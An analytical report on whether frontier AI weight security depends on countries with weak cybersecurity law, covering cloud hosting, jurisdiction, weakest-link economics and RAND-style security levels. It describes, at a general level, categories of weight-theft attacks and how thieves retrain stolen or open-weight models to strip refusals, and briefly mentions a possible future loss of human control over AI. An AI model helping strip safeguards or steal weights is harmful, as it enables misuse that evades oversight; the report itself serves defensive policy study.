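# Does Frontier AI Safety Depend on the Countries with the Weakest Cybersecurity Law?

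## Model weights, data centers and the laws that reach them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States, train and run them in large data centers, many of which belong to other firms and some of which are abroad. A trained model is a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Some countries require companies that hold such files to secure their computers and report break-ins, others require little, and some give their own authorities broad powers to demand access. The protection of frontier AI might therefore be only as strong as the law in the least protective country where a copy is kept. Whether that is so depends on what the file is, where companies keep it and which governments have power over it there.

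### The file and its copies

These models are built on neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple connected units. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strength of each connection so that the model makes fewer mistakes on very large amounts of text and other data. Those strengths are the model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organization RAND (2024) estimated that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage. That much data is hard to move over a network unnoticed, though one large hard disk can hold several terabytes.

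Producing a model's weights is expensive because it takes a lot of compute, or processing power, mostly from specialized chips in data centers. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and leading systems have since become more expensive to train. Running a finished model costs little by comparison, under half a cent for about 750 words by RAND's 2024 estimate. To run the model, a thief with the weights needs only some compute and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

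A copy of a model's weights has everything the original has. The developer also keeps the original, so nothing goes missing that would reveal a theft. Once copies circulate, nobody can recall them. Sites for sharing software and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can delete a model, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined users can still find copies elsewhere. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

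*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines a target for theft other than weights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Such advances halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An engineer can reveal one in a conversation, and a rival can apply it to many later models. But the rival still needs chips, data and skilled staff to use it, whereas a stolen weight file works at once. Developers never had exclusive access to much of their training data, because they scrape it from public sources or buy it from brokers. Weights are the easiest of these assets to protect, because a company can keep them on a limited number of guarded servers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that protecting "that one file" took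 up almost half of the job (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*).

Ordinary customers never receive the model's weights. They send a request over the internet to the provider's machines, which run the model and return the answer. The provider can log the request, block it, repair a fault for everyone at once or close the account. The companies keep this kind of control over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which customers can also reach through Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's product documentation, *Claude Fable 5*, automatic filters block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology, and customers must agree to share their data with Anthropic so that it can detect patterns of misuse that no single exchange would reveal.

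Someone who holds the weights can avoid all of these controls. Filters that run outside the model do not come with the file, and further training can undo the refusals that the developer trained into the model. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. RAND notes that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy has no further value. Security therefore matters only for models that their developers mean to keep closed.

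### From the training cluster to the customer

Developers start making copies of a closed model before it is finished. A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and engineers save the weights at intervals so that they don't have to start over if hardware fails. When training ends, the developer keeps backups of the final version and passes it to the teams that test it. At this stage the weights may still be in only one or two places, though not necessarily on the developer's own property. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Anthropic has spread its compute across AWS, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers.

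Model weights spread more widely during inference, when a trained model answers requests. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, contrasts training with inference, which has to expand across rented chips, shared buildings and distant sites while the weights stay the same through millions of requests. An attacker therefore has more places to try and a target that does not change.

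AWS launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 in two of its Regions (local groups of data centers), Northern Virginia and Stockholm. Anthropic temporarily withdrew the model that month. After it returned, the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod queried AWS's systems and reported in *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた* that Fable 5 was active in Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo. Its successor, Fable 5.1, came out in September, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 33 commercial Regions from which customers can call the model, including the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Mumbai.

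There may be fewer than 33 copies of the weights. None of the 33 Regions offers to process requests only locally. AWS routes each request to wherever it has capacity, and only the Regions that do the processing need the weights on their chips. The AWS documentation names the possible destinations for the North American route, four Regions in the United States and two in Canada, but names none for the global route. A customer in Dubai may be using a copy in Ohio, so the public list of Regions gives only an upper limit on how many places within AWS's commercial network hold the weights.

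AWS looks after these copies. Its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, keeps each developer's models in a separate account that the developer cannot enter. However good their own security is, Anthropic and its competitors therefore depend on Amazon's for the copies that serve Amazon's customers. AWS offers more than 100 models on Bedrock, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and makes xAI's Grok 4.6 available in every Region where the service exists. Customers also have some control over location, because they can copy certain models they have customized from one Region to another, as AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026) describes.

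Companies could keep the weights in fewer, more secure places. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that would meet the highest of RAND's five security levels and withstand the most advanced state attackers. RAND says they can be built now with proven technology. But these sites would limit outside connections, run fixed software and admit few people, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Companies that sell to the general public want their models online at all times and in many markets, so their weights will probably remain scattered.

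### Whose law applies

Up to four bodies of law can apply to a single copy of a model. The first is the law of the home country, where the developer has its headquarters. That country's government can act through the company wherever the servers are. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1 (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). During the standoff, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) to expect another one within weeks of its end. This power is considerable, but it works because the developer obeys, and a thief who holds a copy lacks the developer's reasons to obey.

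The host country is the country where the data center is located. Its police can enter the building, its courts can order the seizure of equipment, and its laws bind the people who work there. Some governments can also require a company or its staff to hand over data or open a system, a power known as compelled access.

The data center's operator may come from a third country, which brings in another government. Cloud Atlas' *Amazon Bedrock*, an entry in a small online directory of cloud services, lists the service as subject to two US statutes because Amazon is a US company. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that a US provider controls, even when the server is abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act obliges providers to help with surveillance of foreigners outside the United States. Congress wrote both with communications and customer records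 in mind, and it is less certain how far either would extend to a file of weights.

Export law follows goods across borders. In *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis advises data centers that US controls can cover a chip from import to disposal, including its use, storage and resale within a country. The firm adds that the United States claims authority over some items made entirely abroad with US technology. A data center in a third country may therefore be subject to US export controls on its hardware even if neither its owner nor its customers are American.

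Suppose a copy of Fable 5 runs on Amazon's machines in Stockholm. Swedish police and courts have power over the site, and European Union rules on security and data apply to its operation. Anthropic and Amazon are both based in the United States, whose export controls may cover the chips. If a local company owned the building and the servers, its obligations would replace Amazon's. These legal demands can conflict. Morgan Lewis warns, for instance, that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them.

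### Cybersecurity law, data law and AI law

Discussions of "weak" countries often confuse three kinds of law. One of them, cybersecurity law, requires organizations to protect computer systems and, in many countries, to report successful attacks. The EU's NIS2 Directive, for example, requires cloud providers, data center operators and others to manage their security risks and to give the authorities a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

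Data law, which includes the CLOUD Act, governs where data may go and who may demand it. The Act provides a lawful way to obtain a server's contents but does not make the server harder to break into.

AI laws regulate models and those who develop or use them, and they can include cybersecurity duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI risk management was still largely voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legally required.

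A country can be strict in one of these respects and not in another. It might hold data center operators to demanding security standards but also give its intelligence services wide powers to compel access. A developer there could be fairly comfortable about the risk from criminals and still worry about the host government. Ranking countries by their cybersecurity statutes alone would not reflect both risks.

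### What safety covers

Poorly secured model weights threaten safety in three ways. The most direct is misuse of a stolen model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how a thief could strip out the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. The harm would depend on what the model can do without its safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

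Governments could also lose oversight of how AI models are used. If states agreed to limit what AI systems may do, inspectors would have to monitor every place where a covered model runs, and they would miss any use of a copy they did not know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining the weights to a few known data centers, and argues that keeping them highly secure may be the only chance to monitor use at all.

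The remaining harm comes from incidents that nobody learns about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, although research indicated that AI data centers might not withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is equally consistent with no frontier model having been stolen and with a theft that the victim failed to notice or chose not to disclose. Without a duty to report, other developers cannot learn from the attack and governments cannot prepare for what the thief may do.

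Securing a model's weights does not ensure that the model behaves well. A model that never leaves its data center can still write faulty code or give misleading advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such malfunctions, along with a possible future loss of human control over AI, as a separate class of risk from deliberate misuse. Anthropic has told prospective investors that its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press article *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Better protection of the weights would not remove that risk. Secure weights are therefore at most one condition of safe AI, and keeping them secure depends on more than the host country's law.

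## The argument that security is only as good as the weakest country

A developer that keeps its weights in several countries has to protect every copy, because a thief needs only one. This looks like a weakest-link problem, in which the least protected member sets the protection of all. Long before frontier models existed, economists worked out when such problems arise and how people behave in them, and the conditions are stricter than the phrase "weakest link" suggests.

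### Minimum, sum and maximum

The theory concerns public goods, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is an example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether AI safety is another. A company pays for its own safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to free ride by relying on the precautions of others.

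How much free riding to expect depends on how the members' efforts combine. Economists long assumed that efforts simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n members and X is the protection they all receive, the three rules are:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

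Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses the defense of a city to illustrate three ways individual efforts can combine to provide security. If the strength of a single wall depends on the combined labor of its builders, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts. If the wall varies in height and the city is only as safe as the wall's lowest point, safety depends on the minimum effort. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the maximum effort.

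Varian then works out how much effort, xᵢ, each member would choose. Member i gains vᵢ if the system holds and bears a cost of cᵢ for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is P(X)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ, where P(X) is the probability that the system holds. Each further unit of effort raises that probability by less than the one before. A member acting alone would therefore stop adding effort at some point, and members with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, would stop later.

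Suppose that, acting alone, A would provide 10 units of effort and B would provide 4. Under the sum rule, A provides all 10 and B free rides, providing nothing, because A's effort already exceeds the 4 units at which B would stop. A still does too little for the group because A ignores B's gain. In Varian's model the best-shot rule gives the same result, but Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall is worse under the best-shot rule than under the sum rule.

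Under the weakest-link rule, both provide 4. A would waste any effort beyond B's, and B cannot free ride, because cutting its own effort would lower its own protection. Any equal level between 0 and 4 is stable, but both prefer 4 and will settle there if one moves first and the other can see it. If the members are identical, they reach the level that is best for the group, whatever its size. If they differ, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost limits the whole group's protection, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions in experiments with people and strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot.

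In a true weakest-link problem, the difficulty is therefore a country that has little to lose or finds security expensive, rather than one that is shirking in the usual sense. A country that hosts data centers but has no frontier developer of its own might fit this description. Other countries can pay to raise its effort. *COVID-19 Activities* (2023), an economic analysis of the pandemic, calls this shoring up and warns that it brings back free riding, since each rich country would rather another one paid. The prospects for shoring up get worse when there are more weak countries and, less obviously, when there are more countries able to help them.

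The smallest contribution may not be the only one that matters. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight, so that X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If every weight is one, X is the sum of the contributions. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero, X is the weakest link. Between these two cases, the smallest contribution counts most but the others still help. Economists call goods like this "weaker-link" goods. According to *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), countries can set up self-enforcing arrangements for such goods that leave them better off than acting separately.

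None of these formulas includes an attacker, though Varian adds one in a short final section. The outcome there depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's costs are lower relative to its potential loss than the attacker's are relative to its potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the reverse is true, the defender has to make its maximum effort. But the argument about countries depends on the attacker choosing between sites, which can't happen in this model because it has only one defender.

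### The five premises

Applied to frontier AI, the argument has five premises:

1. A copy of the weights is as useful to a thief from any site as from the best-defended one.
2. The strength of a country's law changes how well operators protect the data centers there.
3. Companies keep weights, and the compute that runs them, in countries with weak law.
4. Capable attackers choose the weak site.
5. The theft makes frontier AI less safe.

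Together, these five claims imply that the safety of frontier AI depends on the countries with the weakest cybersecurity law, but the conclusion does not follow if any of them is false.

A copy stolen abroad may be less useful than one stolen at home. A company might keep only older or smaller models at its foreign sites, or encrypt the weights so that they run only on particular chips. A thief might then prefer the harder target at home.

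Even if foreign sites are less secure, weak law may not be the reason. An operator may apply the same controls everywhere, whatever local law requires, and still have worse-trained guards or more corruptible staff in one country. A stricter law there would change little. The term "weak law" also has to cover both lax security duties and sweeping powers to compel access, and a country can have one without the other.

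Security depends on the least protective country among those that hold a copy of the frontier weights. A country without a copy does not weaken that security, even if it has no cybersecurity law. The countries that do hold copies may be far fewer and richer than those with the world's weakest legal systems.

Attackers may also ignore the weak site and go where they already have a stolen password or a cooperative employee, or where the newest model is. In that case a badly protected foreign site would still add to the total risk, but better protection at home would reduce it. Weak law abroad would be one problem among several, and security would not be only as good as the weakest country.

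Finally, a successful theft may do little harm to anyone but the developer. If an open-weight model with the same abilities is already available, the stolen copy gives criminals nothing new. The premise about safety is therefore strongest for models much more capable than any that people can download.

The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five hold. In practice, most of the premises are true to some degree and for some models, so it is more useful to ask how much of the risk comes through this route.

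### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a developer keeps one copy of its weights at home and one abroad, and the annual risk of theft is 2% at the home site and 10% at the foreign site. All figures in this example are invented.

If the two sites fail independently, the chance that neither loses its copy is 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%, so the chance of at least one theft is 11.8%. The table compares this case with one in which a single attacker looks at both sites and attacks only the weaker one.

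| Risk at home | Risk abroad | Total if sites fail independently | Total if the attacker picks the weaker site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 11.8% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 2% | 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.0% | 2% |
| 2% | no copy | 2% | 2% |

If failures are independent, halving the home risk lowers the total only to 10.9%, while halving the foreign risk lowers it to 6.9%. The difference arises mostly because there is more risk to remove abroad, so it supports the weakest-link argument less than it seems to. Cutting the foreign risk from 10% to 9% gives a total of 10.8%, almost the same as cutting a point at home. Small independent risks roughly add up, so removing a point of risk helps about as much in either place. Foreign improvements deserve priority if they cost less per point, which is plausible for a neglected site but has to be shown.

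The minimum rule applies strictly only in the last column. In that case, improving security at the home site doesn't reduce overall risk, because the attacker would choose the foreign site anyway. Each percentage point cut from the foreign site's risk lowers overall risk by a full point until the foreign risk falls to 2%, when the attacker becomes indifferent between the two sites.

Suppose both countries have equally strict laws and each site has a 2% risk of theft. If the sites fail independently, the total risk is about 4%, twice that of a single site. The difference comes from the number of copies, not the law. Ten such sites would have a total risk of about 18%, which is higher than that of the original pair with its weak foreign site. In that pair, deleting the foreign copy would cut the total to 2%, whereas bringing the foreign site up to the home standard would cut it only to about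 4%. A developer worried about theft might do better to keep fewer copies than to lobby for stricter laws, though it would lose some foreign business.

Real sites are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same company often runs them with the same software. Suppose there is a 5% annual chance of a breach at the developer, such as a stolen administrator's password, that exposes every copy at once. The original pair's total risk rises from 11.8% to 16.2%. If the developer kept only its home site, the risk would still be 6.9%, most of it from the shared weakness, which no change in foreign law would affect.

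### Weights, compute and incident reports

People want common rules for other tasks besides protecting weights. Governments may also want to know who uses large amounts of compute and to hear about serious incidents. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, distinguishes AI problems that depend on a single actor from those that depend on a combination of actors. The three tasks differ in this respect, and so do their remedies.

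The security of model weights comes closest to following the minimum rule, under which the least secure site determines overall security, at least when the sites hold the same model and an attacker can compare them. But the rule applies only to local protections. A developer that vets its own staff or encrypts its files makes every copy safer.

Where security does depend on the weakest party, Varian shows that the law has to set a standard of due care and make a party pay damages only if it fell below that standard. Making each party pay for any theft at its site is not enough. With a due-care standard, each party has a reason to meet it and to expect the others to do so, which steers them toward the best of the many security levels at which they could match each other. This is the main economic argument for a security baseline.

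Compute oversight also seems to follow the minimum rule, because a customer refused by one provider can try another. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, described something similar in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, on the US AI Diffusion rules. Before those rules, he said, China could access advanced chips by renting from cloud companies or through data centers built where the United States had little control. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international action on compute providers.

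A small data center can hold a complete copy of a model, but a country with a few hundred advanced chips cannot host a training run that needs many thousands, however lax its rules. Oversight of training may therefore follow what *COVID-19 Activities* describes as a threshold rule, under which joint effort benefits no one until it passes a certain point. Oversight would start to be effective once too little compute remained outside it for a frontier run, which would depend on the countries with the most chips. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from financial regulation, similarly calls unanimity unrealistic and says that agreement among the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would help considerably. Even with such an agreement, a small unsupervised site could be enough to run a stolen model.

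The benefit of incident reporting is closer to the sum of what each country contributes. If a developer in one country reports how intruders got in, developers everywhere can close the same gap, even if other countries require no reports. Each missing report reduces what everyone knows, but the other reports remain useful. A country that requires reporting therefore gains something even if no other country follows. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for states with enough resources and incentive to provide a public good whatever others do. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, could be in that position.

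One objection comes from the pandemic. *COVID-19 Activities* treats knowledge about the disease as the sum of what countries contribute, but tracking outbreaks as a weakest-link task, because an infection that one country overlooks can spread to all. An unreported theft of model weights is similar. Reports of other thefts would not reveal that criminals had this model, so the least attentive country could leave everyone unprepared for that rare event. But most incident reports describe more ordinary methods and faults that are likely to appear at more than one site, and one country may report what another misses.

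If the benefit of reporting depends mostly on the sum of everyone's reports, the main danger is free riding. A company that reports a break-in may suffer bad publicity and lawsuits, while its competitors learn from the report without those harms, so each company would rather read the others' reports than file its own. For the sum case, Varian finds that the penalty should fall on whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. For incidents, that would usually be the developer or data center operator that discovered the problem, whatever country it is in.

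### The case for exploitable gaps

Many writers on AI governance argue that differences between national laws create gaps that someone will exploit. Most are referring to companies that relocate to avoid stricter rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls regulatory arbitrage. Such moves could explain how model weights end up in countries with weak law, but they are not evidence that thieves follow the weights there.

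In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University essay, Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. Marwala argues that if one country demands strict stress tests for advanced models and another does not, developers might move, and avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. This is plausible, but the essay names no developer that has moved. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also states, by analogy with finance, that uneven adoption of rules creates regulatory havens. But banks can book a transaction in another country fairly easily, whereas a large data center takes years to build and needs a lot of electricity.

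There is better evidence that companies take advantage of lenient regulators. An article in ProMarket says that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the EU's data protection law. It also says that the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in shaping EU rules on AI. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes such strategic behavior by companies and countries as an overlooked side of the subject. These are cases of influence over regulators, though, and a company that wants light privacy enforcement may still guard its own model weights closely because it loses money if someone steals them.

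Radanliev, in *Frontier AI regulation*, comes closer to a claim about attackers, arguing that the lack of a unified framework has created vulnerabilities they can exploit at scale. Radanliev bases this on a comparison of national and international policies. But the threats discussed include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs private training data from a model. Both are technical attacks that work the same way under any legal system. Stricter law might make operators defend against them better, but a comparison of policies cannot show whether it does.

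Industry has instead used the relocation argument as a reason to keep requirements light. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper disputes the premise and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. Advocates of common rules and opponents of new ones both assume that developers move easily, and both would benefit from showing how often this happens.

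Common rules also have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions lost sovereignty, fewer chances to try different rules, and long negotiations between countries with different priorities. ProMarket's article uses the term "benign fragmentation" for a world in which countries accept some evasion to avoid conflict or keep their autonomy. How benign that would be for frontier AI depends on whether the gaps between their rules lead to stolen models or only to less paperwork.

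*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) is the most direct treatment of keeping model weights abroad. It lists risks including theft by foreign intelligence services and insiders, and host governments' powers to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations. It notes that even close allies' laws do not always match US interests, but says none of these risks necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable, and that much depends on who runs the site and what work it does. The paper does not yet estimate how likely or how severe each threat is. Brookings plans to do that in later research, and to map how access powers vary between countries.

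## How model weights are protected, and what depends on the host country

A thief who reaches a copy of a model's weights may still not get a working model, because developers can encrypt the file, seal it inside chips and limit how fast data leaves the building. The weakest-country argument depends on a copy being equally useful to a thief whichever site it comes from, which is true of an unprotected file but may not be true of a protected one. Some protections work the same way in every country, while others need reliable police and a government that does not want the weights for itself.

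### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses the scale that RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It included a method if it found evidence that attackers had used it on real systems, or if enough of the experts vouched for it.

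The 38 attack methods fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining access controls, and bypassing the main security system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks, physical access to the machines, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people (human intelligence). Hackers can work from another continent, beyond the reach of the host country's police. Someone who wants to enter the building or recruit a technician usually has to come closer, so local policing matters more.

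RAND also divides attackers into five classes by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states on their highest-priority operations. The experts estimated each class's chance of succeeding with each method in a single operation against an ordinary technology company. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for criminals may have no defense against those eight. The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker classes but much less about states, whose best operations rarely become public.

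The class of attacker that a system should stop defines its security level. Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, a cloud provider's data centers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, guarded buildings, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
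| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal employees | Central storage of weights, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, personal protection for key staff |

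SL4 adds confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside the protected part of the processor that works on it. RAND also recommends independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one can fail without exposing the weights.

RAND offers these lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a compliance regime. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If SL3 measures are enough, a developer needs fairly little from a host government. If nothing stops a determined great power, choosing a host country carefully protects only against weaker attackers.

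A company cannot make up for a gap in one category by spending more on another. RAND warns that a thief can still steal the weights from a less secure copy, even when the rest of the company's security is comprehensive. This supports the weakest-link argument for copies of the weights, but the less secure copy could just as easily be in a research office in California as in a data center abroad.

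### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is working toward that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is version 0.1 of its draft standard. The draft is meant to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

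It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that many high-security organizations already use. An overlay keeps the catalog's wording and adds instructions to it. For example, the catalog requires two people to approve whichever sensitive actions the organization selects. The overlay adds that for operations on the weights, at least one of them must hold the highest of five internal clearances.

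The draft covers 43 controls in ten families. SL5 would need many more, but Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The design centers on "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that alone have direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly, and anything too large for the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted disks. The wider SL5 network around the enclaves has no outside connections.

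This design rules out selling a model to the public through dozens of cloud regions. Thiergart and colleagues intend it for a company whose models do much of its own AI research and are worth more in internal use than on sale. RAND's proposed high-security inference data centers would likewise serve only selected users. A developer that applied SL5 to its best model would probably keep it at a few sites, and could put them all in countries it trusts. Weak host countries are therefore mainly a problem for models that companies sell widely under lower levels of protection.

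Some secrets, such as the techniques behind AI progress, cannot be kept inside an enclave. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to these techniques. They identify 44 ways such insights can leak, again in nine categories, and define five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker. The people they consulted rated human intelligence and other non-hacking threats as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs.

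The main defense is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. The lowest two levels mostly extend ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal information classification and an insider-threat program. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two to require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work and travel. These measures would disrupt research more than equivalent protection for weights, because researchers use the secrets in their everyday work. A company could reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights but only the second level for its insights.

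The protection of research insights depends mainly on the countries where the researchers work. A foreign data center that only runs a finished model doesn't need the company's research notes, though anyone who obtains the weights can work out some of the techniques used to train the model. Tighter rules for data centers would do little to stop an engineer in another country from taking insights to a new employer.

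### Protections that work in any country

A developer can use encryption and access rules in any country. If the disks in a foreign data center hold only encrypted weights and the keys are kept elsewhere, someone who steals the disks cannot use the weights. The developer can also require two people to approve any operation on the weights, one of whom works at headquarters, so that no group of local employees can act alone.

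But the accelerator, the specialized chip that runs the model, has to decrypt the weights to use them. Thiergart and colleagues describe how to do this without trusting the computer around the chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the accelerator. The accelerator uses keys protected in its hardware to sign a record of its identity and the software it started with. The developer sends the encrypted weights only if this record is correct, and the accelerator decrypts them only in its own protected memory. Someone with full control of the surrounding computer, including the site's operator, cannot read that memory.

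Hardware that limits outgoing data adds protection in case the other measures fail. If the weights have size S and the hardware lets out at most B per second, copying them over the network takes at least S/B seconds. With 2 terabytes of weights and a limit of 1 megabyte per second (both figures are invented), a theft would take about 23 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. The same connection could carry text to about 5,000 customers at once, at 200 characters per second each. A site with ten times as many customers would need ten times the capacity, which would cut the minimum time for a theft to just over two days.

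The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production use.

If all these protections work, the premise that every copy is equally useful to a thief is false. A thief would get only an unreadable file from a well-protected foreign site, but might find a readable one at a less secure office in the developer's home country. However, a flaw in these protections would affect every site that relies on them, and no host country's law could fix it.

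Current chips do not provide this level of protection. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a protected area in the computer's main processor, and that commercial chip security is not designed to withstand physical attacks. The draft therefore recommends tamper protection around the parts of the chip that hold unencrypted data. It also recommends that developers approach chipmakers early, because such features take years to design. Until chips have them, a sealed copy is safe only while nobody hostile has the hardware and enough time to work on it, so the building's physical security still matters.

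### Protections that need the host country

A company can pay for walls, guards and alarms in any country, but it may need help from the local authorities when an alarm goes off. The building rules in the SL5 draft come from those for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. Under those rules, someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. Private guards can meet these deadlines, but they will probably need the police if the intruders are armed, and the company cannot control how well trained or honest the local police are.

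Staff vetting depends even more on the country. The draft asks employees to complete a private version of the US government's security clearance form. The company then checks the answers against records it may lawfully consult and repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, most often for the most sensitive jobs. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited because a company cannot see everything a government can. They leave open how to screen non-US citizens or staff at international offices to an equivalent standard. A developer hiring technicians abroad would depend on the quality of local records and on what employers there may legally ask.

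Strict privacy law can also make weights harder to protect, because it limits how employers monitor staff. The draft lists this as an unsolved problem in California and Illinois, which both have stronger data protection than many possible host countries.

Supply chain security also depends partly on where a data center is. At SL3 and above, RAND wants companies to check their whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and a data center has to get much of its building work and maintenance nearby. Some of the most trusted options, such as encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency (NSA) and a program for trusted chip manufacturing, are open only to the US government and its contractors. A developer needs its home government's help to use them, wherever the site is.

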